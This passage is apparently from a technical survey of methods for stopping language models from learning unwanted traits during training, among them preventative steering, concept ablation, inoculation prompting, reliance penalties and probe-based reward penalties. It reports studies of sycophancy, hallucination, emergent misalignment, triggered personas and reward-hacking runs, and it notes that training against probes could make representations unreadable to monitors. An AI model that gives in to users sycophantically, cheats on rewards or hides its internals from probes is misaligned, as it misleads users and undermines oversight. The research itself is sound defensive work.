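In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues compared steering during training with steering a finished model. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination. The models showed these traits in 4 to 34% of cases before fine-tuning and in 89 to 100% after ordinary fine-tuning.

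Preventative steering reduced the traits only partly. At the highest strength tested, sycophancy fell to 27.9% in the Llama model, 59.8% in the smaller Qwen model and 76.4% in the larger one. Hallucination stayed at 94.6%, 77.3% and 70.0% in the same three models. General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, moved by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent.

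Steering after training brought both traits below 6% in every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except for hallucination in the Llama model, where it fell to 40%. These scores can't be compared directly with the much worse ones for preventative steering, because Tang and colleagues steered the original models, which had never learned the traits from the fine-tuning data. Preventative steering had to counter training that pushed the traits close to 100%. The study also measured MMLU only for steering during training, so it doesn't show whether preventative steering preserves ability better. Chen and Arditi gave better preservation of ability as their reason for preferring preventative steering in follow-up experiments in 2025.

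The vectors also changed other behaviour. Hallucination steering made the fine-tuned models much more likely to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the share that the model complied with fell from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama and from 91.2% to 6.3% for the larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, so steering may only have prevented some of that damage. Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, it raised compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered it on another test of unsafe prompts. Each result came from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

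Wang and colleagues also found that reducing sycophancy does not always increase refusals. The training that cut sycophancy by 62% in their largest model raised refusals of direct harmful requests by only 2.1% in relative terms, and refusals declined in the smallest model. When the user added pressure to comply, selected versions of the largest model recovered about 95% of the refusals lost to ordinary sycophantic training.

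### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach with concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes unwanted concepts from activations while the model trains. The candidate directions come from either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The researchers inspect the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and select the directions that represent something the model should not use.

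If the columns of $V$ are the selected directions, scaled to length one and at right angles to each other, training replaces the activation at the chosen layers with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

In the forward pass, the projection removes the selected directions from the activation that later layers receive. In backpropagation, it removes them from the gradient that reaches earlier layers. Removing a direction only from the gradient, as in Goodfire's pirate example, leaves the concept in the activation for later layers to use. If the selected directions carry a general rule such as "act maliciously", ablating them makes that rule less useful for predicting insecure code, but a rule specific to code can still lower the loss.

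Preventative steering adds the same amount to every activation, so it preserves differences between examples in how strongly the trait is present. Ablation removes those differences by setting every activation to zero along the selected directions. This stronger restriction creates a mismatch when training ends and the concept returns to layers that have adapted without it. Later layers may also rebuild the concept from related information, and an ablated concept can reappear in the finished model.

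Casademunt and colleagues report that ablation reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in tests of emergent misalignment, without changing the training data or harming performance on the training task. Kaczér and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison of defences, so their results don't show how it compares with preventative steering under the same conditions.

### Explaining away

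Bhalla and colleagues use one calculation to connect steering, prompting and changes to the reward. They measure how much a concept accounts for a reply by asking how much more likely the reply becomes when they steer the model towards the concept. The concept score is

$$s=\log p_{\text{steered}}(y)-\log p_{\text{plain}}(y)$$

where the first term is the log-probability of reply $y$ with steering and the second is its log-probability without. If raters have rewarded the concept by accident, using this score in the adjusted reward $r'=r-\lambda s$ should remove the accidental part.

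Suppose a flattering reply has a log-probability of −20 under the ordinary model and −17 when researchers steer the model towards flattery. The score is $-17-(-20)=3$, so steering makes the reply about 20 times as likely. With $\lambda=0.1$, a reward of 1.0 becomes $1.0-0.1\times3=0.7$. If steering doesn't make a reply more likely, that reply keeps its full reward of 1.0, so the model gains less from flattery than from other ways of pleasing the raters.

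In DPO the score changes how strongly each pair affects the weights. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and $\Delta s$ the chosen answer's concept score minus the rejected answer's. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta+\lambda\Delta s\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The push on the weights is proportional to one minus that value. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta=0$, so an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5. If $\lambda\Delta s=2$, the weight drops to about 0.12. The concept already accounts for much of the preference, and the model learns less from the pair.

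A prompt can supply the same explanation. Bhalla and colleagues draw on work by Bigelow and colleagues, who found that steering and prompting both shift a model's internal odds that a concept is relevant. Steering raises those odds before the model reads any evidence, while a prompt provides evidence. The two effects add on a logarithmic scale.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the idea on traits they had planted. They rewrote 5% of the training data so that a Llama model would learn to mention goblins, or to be cheerful, formal, overconfident or averse to conflict. Steering, inoculation prompting and reward changes all substantially reduced the traits compared with ordinary DPO. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer.

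Results on the ordinary Dolci data were weaker. Targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, also changed others, because the model's directions for them overlapped. The researchers also tried to reduce four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in physics discussions, but only the drop in made-up links to sensitive resources was statistically reliable. These cases violate the theory's assumption that concepts are independent.

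The results also depended on which answers the researchers steered on. To restore refusals that DPO had weakened, they first steered the model on the chosen answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. This worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the model afterwards, even when they recalculated it. Steering towards refusal on the *rejected* answers worked better because it accounted for the refusals that the data taught the model to avoid. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve results in these tests. Changing the reward gave the most consistent results across models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

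### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and omits it after training. The method doesn't require access to activations, so a developer could use it through a company's fine-tuning service.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models that had learned to write insecure code this way rarely showed emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Prompts about writing code, including one that asked for *secure* code, also brought it back to some degree.

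In an extreme case, *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format of those 90 examples. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought the rate close to zero in most runs, but restoring that instruction raised it to almost 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the persona at substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered it.

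The weakness was smaller when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the model later gave misaligned answers under the original prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Related prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. This matters for reinforcement learning, where models normally learn from their own answers and where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production. The improvement also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

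Preventative steering may have a similar weakness. The vector comes from answers to prompts that asked for the trait, so similar prompts could move activations in the same direction, even though a user cannot type the vector itself into a prompt. A developer should therefore also test a steered model with the prompts used to extract the vector.

### A comparison of in-training defences

The study by Kaczér and colleagues, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared five kinds of defence on Qwen2.5 models. The training data contained subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Besides preventative steering with an evil vector and inoculation prompting, the study tested:

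- A KL penalty, which limits how far the model's output probabilities drift from those of the original model.
- LDIFS, which limits how far its activations drift, measured by squared distance.
- Interleaving, which mixes harmless conversations into the training data.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a selective form of interleaving. They compared how well an aligned model and deliberately misaligned models predicted each harmless example, then used the examples where the misaligned models did worst relative to the aligned one. They left out refusals because too many made the finished model less coherent. The misaligned models had been trained on other topics, so a developer would not need to know in advance what a customer's harmful data looked like.

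The study used four criteria for a defence: it should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, allow normal learning on harmless tasks, and keep answers coherent. The second criterion makes sense for a company that sells fine-tuning, since a customer may have a legitimate use for a model that behaves badly within one narrow task. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Three columns come from training on bad medical advice. The harmless task was arithmetic with swapped symbols, such as a plus sign that meant minus.

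| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Correct answers in hardest arithmetic task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 20.2% | 51.3% | 11.1% | 37.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.9% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 4.8% | 38.4% |
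| Random interleaving | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 38.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.5% | 52.4% | 10.6% | 38.5% |

On average across the four topics, preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% and selected interleaving reduced it by 94.3%. Inoculation prompting worked better in the 32-billion-weight model, where it cut misaligned answers after the legal training from 40.8% to 4.5%. Kaczér and colleagues judged selected interleaving the best overall because it let the model learn both the harmless tasks and the narrow bad behaviour. Steering suppressed both the broad and the narrow misbehaviour, so it did better on this test for a developer who wants neither.

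Its advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights answered 66% of school maths problems correctly before training and 91% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with the evil vector at strength 1 left accuracy at 66%, and strength 5 lowered it to 38%. Training with inoculation prompting reached 91%. Steering plausibly did worse because the model was learning from its own answers, and too few of them were correct to reward. The same vector improved supervised fine-tuning on questions in Faroese, from 40.7% correct to 48.9% over five runs, and Kaczér and colleagues do not know why.

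The winning method uses no interpretability tool, but it may have a weakness that *Conditional misalignment* found in other mixtures of harmful and harmless data. In that study, GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. At 90% insecure code, the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The harmless conversations in those mixtures had not been selected as a defence, so selected examples might protect better. Kaczér and colleagues ranked the defences using general questions similar to the standard ones in that study, and the ranking could change on prompts that resemble the training data.

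### Choosing a layer, a strength and a stopping point

Researchers usually steer at the layer where steering a finished model changes the trait most. Tang and colleagues followed earlier work and steered the smaller Qwen model at layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. For the larger Qwen model, they chose layers at the same relative depth without testing others, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the results for that model. The layer that best brings out a trait in a finished model also may not be the one where steering during training best prevents the model from learning it. Short training runs at two or three layers would show whether the choice matters for a particular model.

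A steering strength from one paper does not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues scaled their direction to length one, while Kaczér and colleagues used the raw difference of means, whose length varies by model and layer. A developer therefore has to test several strengths and measure both the unwanted trait and the intended skill. In the medical experiment, strength 1.5 reduced misaligned general answers from 19.8% to 1.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged, at 49.5%. Strength 5 reduced misaligned general answers to 0.2% but also cut the narrow behaviour to 29.7%. Weaker steering can also produce more incoherent answers than stronger steering. In the code experiment, 55% of general answers were incoherent at strength 1, compared with 19% without steering and 3% at strength 5.

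The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because the developer computes it with the vector or inoculation prompt in place. Measurements from saved versions of the model with the intervention off are more useful. Ending the intervention early and continuing to train on the same data is also risky. Soligo and colleagues found that after a KL penalty had suppressed misalignment, a short period of training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread. The same could happen with steering, so it is safer to keep it on until the model has finished training on the risky examples.

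A trait score can fall even when training has failed in other ways. Broken or repetitive answers may count as free of the trait, so Wang and colleagues kept them in the total and checked quality separately. If a random direction of the same length works equally well, the result is weak evidence that the chosen concept matters. A model that behaves normally under standard prompts but badly under prompts that resemble the training data has learned the trait conditionally. In reinforcement learning, a reward that stops rising soon after steering begins is a reason to end the run. Developers should also measure refusals on more than one test, because the Llama model in Tang and colleagues' study became less safe on one benchmark and safer on another.

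## Penalising reliance on an unwanted concept

Preventative steering and concept ablation alter a model's activations while it trains. A developer can instead leave the activations as they are and add a loss term that grows with an unwanted concept's influence on the output. Fel and colleagues call this reliance shaping and present it as part of a framework named Mechanistic Shaping. Reliance shaping extends Ross and colleagues' penalty from marked pixels to concept directions inside the network. The trained model may still represent the concept, but its output should stay the same when only that concept changes.

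### The procedure

The developer chooses a layer and treats the network as two parts. The layers up to that point, the encoder, turn an input into an activation $z$. The remaining layers, the readout, turn $z$ into a single number $s(z)$, such as the score for one class. Training then runs as follows:

1. Collect examples with and without the concept that match in other respects, such as the same bird on a land background and on a water background.
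2. Run the model on them, subtract one average activation from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives the concept direction $v$.
3. For each training example, calculate an attribution $\nu(z,v)$, which estimates how much the concept affects $s(z)$.
4. Train on the task loss plus the average squared attribution:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal R(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big]$$

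5. Recompute $v$ from the same examples at regular intervals, because training changes how the encoder represents the concept.
6. Repeat the run with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that works best on held-out examples in which the concept and the label disagree.

Squaring the attribution stops positive and negative influences on different examples from cancelling out. Choosing $\lambda$ this way requires some examples in which the concept and the label disagree, even if the training data contain none.

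### Measuring the influence of a concept

Fel and colleagues tested seven attributions. Three of them cover the main design choices:

- Gradient: $\nu=\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$, the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along $v$.
- Gradient-times-input: $\nu=\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle$, the same rate multiplied by how much of the concept the activation contains.
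- Shuffle: $\nu=s(z_{\text{swap}})-s(z)$, the change in the score when the activation receives another example's amount of the concept. If $\tilde z$ is the other example's activation, then $z_{\text{swap}}=z-\langle z,v\rangle v+\langle\tilde z,v\rangle v$.

The other four average the gradient over several points, add random noise along $v$, or delete the concept's component.

For a linear score $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and each of these penalties reduces to $c\,\langle w,v\rangle^2$. The constant $c$ is 1 for the gradient penalty, the average of $\langle z,v\rangle^2$ for gradient-times-input, and twice the variance of $\langle z,v\rangle$ for shuffle. Each penalty is zero exactly when $\langle w,v\rangle=0$, meaning the score does not rely on the concept. If some solution fits the task perfectly and meets this condition, any positive $\lambda$ selects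 it.

The penalties behave differently in deeper networks. The gradient measures only the effect of a very small change, and a curved readout can be flat at one point yet respond to a larger change. Shuffle tests a full-sized change, but the swapped activation may be one the encoder would never produce. Because gradient-times-input is a product, training can reduce it either by making the readout stop using the concept or by making the encoder stop representing it along $v$. A developer who wants only the readout to change can treat $\langle z,v\rangle$ as a constant during backpropagation.

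Penalties that contain a gradient need a second round of backpropagation to compute how each weight affects that gradient. Standard software can do this in a few lines of code. Shuffle needs only an extra pass through the readout.

The penalty must use the gradient of the score, not of the task loss. With a squared error of $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, the gradient of the loss is $(s-y)\,w$, where $w$ is the gradient of the score. This is zero whenever the model fits the example exactly, so a penalty on it would be zero even if the model relied entirely on the unwanted concept to predict the label.

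### Two features that always agree

Suppose every training example has a wanted feature $x_1$ and an unwanted feature $x_2$. Both are $+1$ or both are $-1$, and the label $y$ equals them. The model computes $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Because $x_1=x_2=y$, the squared error is the same for every example:

$$\tfrac12\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

Both weights have the gradient $w_1+w_2-1$. Gradient descent from zero therefore raises them together and stops at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, where the error is zero. If the two features disagree, say $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$, the score is $0.5-0.5=0$, which favours neither label.

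Here $v=(0,1)$, and the gradient penalty adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss. Training stops only where both of these are zero:

$$w_1+w_2-1=0,\qquad w_1+w_2-1+2\lambda w_2=0$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2\lambda w_2=0$, so the only solution is $(1,0)$. The model now follows the wanted feature when the two features disagree. Any positive $\lambda$ gives this result, though training takes longer if $\lambda$ is very small.

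The value of $\lambda$ starts to matter when the wanted feature is the worse predictor. If $x_1$ matches the label in only 90% of examples while $x_2$ always matches it, ordinary training gives the weights $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are about $(0.29,\,0.64)$, and the model's prediction still follows the unwanted feature when the two features disagree. With $\lambda=1$ they are about $(0.68,\,0.15)$, and the prediction follows the wanted feature instead.

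Preventative steering would not determine which pair of weights training selects in the original example. It adds a constant to $x_2$. If the score includes its own adjustable constant, training can cancel the addition, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 still fits perfectly. Fel and colleagues prove this for linear scores in general. However, when the score is linear and the loss is squared error, adding random noise along $v$ has the same effect as the gradient penalty, so a developer could use that instead.

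### Birds on the wrong background

The example leaves out the encoder, which in a real network can change what the features are. Fel and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a standard benchmark in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds and the background usually matches the type of bird. They built a harder version in which all 2,066 training pictures showed a land bird on land or a water bird on water. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

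They trained a classifier on top of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and recomputed the direction every 100 steps from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. When all of the model's weights could change, ordinary training reached 51.6%, and training with a penalty on the model's last layer reached between 93 and 97.7%, depending on the penalty, averaged over three runs.

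Moving the penalty to an earlier layer, block 9, left more layers after it and so made the readout more complicated. Accuracy fell to between 85.9% for gradient-times-input and 93.8% for shuffle. When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only a small readout, all seven penalties exceeded 94%. Methods that delete the background direction from the activations did about as well with the frozen model, but the penalties had the advantage that a probe could still detect the background afterwards.

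These results depend on the 64 pairs, which showed how the background changes an activation. The training pictures did not contain that information. The calculation did not use the birds' class labels, but a developer who knows them should also try adding the labelled pairs to the training set, which may be simpler.

### Recomputing the direction

If the penalised direction stays fixed, the encoder can move the concept to a new direction where the penalty has no effect, and the readout can use it again. In the Waterbirds runs, the concept's current direction drifted away from the penalised one unless the researchers updated the penalty. How often to update it depends on how quickly the concept moves, which depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would still reduce the task loss.

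Fel and colleagues compared three update intervals using gradient-times-input and a learning rate of one millionth. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one. A developer can detect this renewed reliance by measuring the attribution along a freshly computed direction at every step; the interval is too long if the attribution rises between updates.

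The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains why a penalty can work even when the model could get around it. Gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If the model can do the task only with the unwanted concept, gradient descent will strongly favour ways around the penalty. If a different rule also works, the penalty only has to be harder to get around than that rule is to learn. In Waterbirds, the model can learn such a rule because the bird's shape also predicts its class.

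The essay raises a greater concern about the updates themselves. Refitting a probe every 100 steps and training against it each time could produce a model whose representations are hard for any probe to read. Fel and colleagues updated their direction at this interval on Waterbirds, so anyone who copies their procedure should test the resulting model with newly fitted probes.

### Why the best detector is the wrong direction to penalise

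The difference of means can be a better direction to penalise than the direction of an accurate concept probe. With DINOv2 frozen and a gradient-times-input penalty, it gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the probe's direction from the same data. The gap was similar for linear and nonlinear readouts. When the researchers randomly perturbed the penalised direction, accuracy fell as the direction moved further from the difference of means.

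The résumé screener with two-number activations shows the cause. Its difference of means was $(1,0)$, and the best probe's direction was $(1,-1)$. Suppose the developer penalises reliance along the probe's direction. Scoring weights of $(1,1)$ then incur no penalty, because $\langle(1,1),(1,-1)\rangle=0$. But a change in gender still moves the activation by $(1,0)$ and so changes the score by one point. A penalty along $(1,0)$ would have forced the first weight to zero.

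More generally, if the concept moves activations along $v$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the best linear probe points along

$$w^\star\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}v$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. This makes the probe better at detecting the concept, but it now points in the direction the concept moves the activation only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in all directions.

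Fel and colleagues also tried a range of directions between these two and beyond. For each direction they multiplied how well it predicts the concept, $R^2$, by a power of how much activations vary along it, $V$, and looked for the direction that maximised

$$R^2(v)\;V(v)^{\gamma}$$

$\gamma=0$ gives the best linear predictor, and $\gamma=1$ the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the direction of greatest variation, regardless of the concept. Worst-group accuracy was only 61 to 63% at $\gamma=0$, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then declined. Near $\gamma=1.5$, the nonlinear readout gained about 1.5 percentage points over the difference of means, which hardly justifies an extra search.

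A sparse autoencoder has both kinds of direction for each dictionary entry. One set of weights detects the entry in an activation. The other set, which is the one to penalise, adds the entry back when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation.

### Rules with conditions

The penalty can also apply only in certain contexts. Fel and colleagues applied it only when a chosen sparse autoencoder feature was active. They used this to train an image classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise, without annotating the tees.

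The researchers checked the rule by covering parts of the pictures. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. When there was no tee, the classifier behaved like one trained to rely on the ball. Covering part of the input tests reliance directly, so these results are stronger evidence than the heat maps they also produced.

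### Letting an AI agent find the shortcut

The methods described so far require a person to know which concept to penalise. Fel and colleagues tried to automate this step for a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on the image, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Half of the 1,152 training images showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

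The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of RAD-DINO, an image model for radiology, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted. Claude rated how likely each feature was to be a shortcut on a scale from 0 to 10. In one version of the prompt, the researchers explained the problem with drains. In a second, they said only that some features might correlate with the disease without being evidence for it. The first version led to 24 selected features and the second to 38, including features for electrode leads, printed text and image borders. The two lists shared 18 features.

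To turn the list of selected features into a direction, the researchers ranked a separate set of 600 images by how strongly they activated those features. They paired images from the top 40% with images from the bottom 40% that had the same diagnosis, and computed the difference between the two groups' means. They then added further directions along which the pairs differed. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because a drain can enter from either side and at various angles.

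Without shaping, the classifier scored 33.3% on its worst group. The same classifier trained on balanced data, in which drains did not predict the disease, scored 56.0%. A penalty based on drain labels from an automatic detector closed most of this gap. Several penalties that used the agent's directions matched or exceeded 56.0%.

This result is promising for choosing concepts, but it gives little evidence about building a usable classifier. A coin flip would score about 50% on each group. Each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changed that group's accuracy by four percentage points. The pipeline also used some drain labels. The researchers balanced the 600 images with them and chose settings, such as the number of directions, on 100 validation patients whose drain status they knew.

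### How neutral-looking data can teach sycophancy

Anyone who looked at the training data for Waterbirds or the X-rays could have seen the shortcut. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where no shortcut seems visible in the data. They studied OLMo 3, a family of language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged the answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

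For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, even though the DPO data appeared to discourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the DPO examples had more than one turn, and only 11 of those involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the chosen answer never wrongly gave in to the user. When a user's message contained a false premise and exactly one of the two answers endorsed it, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

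Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the answers. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. DPO rewards an answer for being more likely under the trained model than under the starting model. If model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

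$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This rewards whatever distinguishes $C$ from $R$, including habits that aren't visible in any single answer. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' sycophancy rates, then $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ should predict the trained model's rate. Across 15 pairs of models, it did so fairly well ($R^2=0.76$).

Swapping the labels gave the clearest evidence. Training on the original pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on the same pairs with the small model's answers marked as chosen produced 0.6%. The swap also reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, compared with 58% for the original labels. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much.

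Filtering doesn't remove the signal because it is spread across the data. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the change DPO made to the model's activations. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked on a different unwanted behaviour. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

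Other work disputes how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks at successive stages of training and found that most of the behaviour came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often added little or nothing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found, in three datasets of human preferences, that people favoured validating answers only somewhat, and often where agreement was appropriate. The source of the preference pairs may explain part of the disagreement. When Blank and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a mixture of writers, its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. After they regenerated the answers with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled its sycophancy.

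DPO made OLMo 3 give in more often only when the user's challenge named no alternative answer, and shaping could prevent that increase. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it.

### Shaping preference training

Fel and colleagues used the OLMo case to test whether a model could learn what was useful in these pairs without becoming more sycophantic. The readout was the preference margin, the amount by which the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. A penalty on this margin discourages the model from preferring an answer because of anything along the sycophancy direction.

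They took the direction from the pre-DPO model. The best direction for steering contrasted replies that gave in and apologised with replies that politely held firm, and steering with it could move the rate anywhere from 0 to 90%. Replies that contained only an answer letter gave a weaker direction. One run that the paper documents in detail used a gradient-times-input penalty with $\lambda=0.3$ after layer 17 of 32. Every 10 steps, the researchers recomputed the direction and averaged it with the previous one.

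The goal was the sycophancy of the model before DPO combined with the abilities of the model after it. Fel and colleagues used a lower learning rate as a yardstick, since it makes a model learn less of everything, good and bad. For the 7-billion-weight model, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Result during DPO |
|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input penalty | Sycophancy near its level before DPO, with nearly all of the gains on six ability benchmarks |
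| Preventative steering with the same direction | Better than a lower learning rate, but short of the penalty |
| Data filtering, reward shaping, inoculation prompting | About the same trade-off as a lower learning rate |
| Shuffle and noise penalties | Similarly poor |

Reward shaping fails here because it relies on the chosen and rejected answers having different concept scores. In the version from *Anatomy of Post-Training*, an answer's concept score is the highest projection of any of its tokens onto the trait direction, and a pair loses influence on training when the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. If neither answer looks sycophantic, the scores hardly differ and the pair keeps its full influence. Inoculation prompting has the same problem, because a prompt that asks for sycophancy does little to explain an answer that shows none.

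Fel and colleagues suspect that the shuffle and noise penalties failed for a similar reason: both need some sign of the behaviour in the data. They suggest that gradient-times-input and preventative steering don't need sycophantic examples because these methods strongly change the direction of the weight updates themselves. They did not test this explanation.

The linear formulas fit the explanation for shuffle. If the answers contain nearly equal amounts of the concept, swapping those amounts changes almost nothing. Suppose $\langle z,v\rangle$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across the answers. Then $c$ is about 9 for gradient-times-input but only 0.02 for shuffle. This explanation can't be complete, because a larger $\lambda$ would compensate for the smaller $c$ in a linear model, and the noise penalty doesn't depend on how much the answers vary. A developer should therefore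 not assume that a penalty that worked on images will work on preferences.

To locate the change inside the model, the researchers copied five consecutive layers from the shaped model into the one trained with ordinary DPO. When those layers ended at or just after the penalty layer, the copy achieved up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept the benchmark average within 0.6 points. Copying single layers from beyond the penalty layer had no effect. So shaping had mostly changed how the model produces the activation, although the penalty nominally concerns how later layers use it. A newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy, so the encoder still represented it.

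Gradient-times-input also worked on OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 32 billion. The best $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 1 for each model, so a short search was enough. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because ordinary DPO made it only slightly more sycophantic and the uncertainty was large relative to that increase. Goodfire ran all of these shaping experiments, and its sycophancy tests covered only challenges to multiple-choice answers.

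For developers who control how the preference pairs are made, Blank and colleagues recommend a simpler option: taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by having a judge model pick answers from a large pool of models. The half of OLMo's data that came from such a pool raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. Shaping is more useful when the pairs already exist and would be expensive to replace, or when the developer doesn't know which models wrote them.

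## Using internal scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

When an unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking first appears during reinforcement learning, developers can run a probe on each new answer and use the probe's score to adjust the reward. Fel and colleagues call this expression shaping, because it discourages answers in which the concept the probe detects appears. The score can supplement a task reward, such as a test of whether the model solved a puzzle, or it can be the entire reward.

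### From a probe score to a reward

A probe gives one score per token, while a reward is usually one number per answer. Developers therefore combine the token scores, for instance by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The maximum suits brief events, such as an agent opening a forbidden file, which takes only a few tokens out of thousands and would hardly change the mean. Developers then use the combined score as $s$ in the adjusted reward $r'=r-\lambda s$.

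Fel and colleagues used this formula with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that generates a group of runs for the same task and compares their rewards. A run is everything the model writes while working on the task, including its commands to open files. Runs that earn more than the group average become more likely, and the others become less likely. For each run, the researchers took the highest score of any token, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. A standardised score of +1.5 means the run looked much more like cheating than the average run in its group.

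Suppose $\lambda=0.4$. One run cheats, solves the task at the first attempt and earns 1.0, with a standardised score of +1.5. An honest run needs a second attempt and earns 0.9, with a score of −0.5. The adjusted rewards are

$$1.0-0.4\times1.5=0.4,\qquad 0.9-0.4\times(-0.5)=1.1$$

Without the adjustment, training favours the cheating run. With it, the honest run earns almost three times as much.

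Standardising makes the scores in each group average zero, so some runs lose reward even if none cheated. Fel and colleagues limited this by shrinking $\lambda$ whenever the task rewards in a group varied less than they had at the start of training, down to zero when the rewards were identical. The same rule removes the penalty when every run in a group cheats and earns the maximum task reward, so the penalty has to take effect before cheating becomes universal.

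### Two ways to lower the score

Let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the answer $\tau$, and let $C_\theta(\tau)$ be the penalty calculated from the probe's scores for that answer. The expected penalty is

$$\omega(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,C_\theta(\tau)$$

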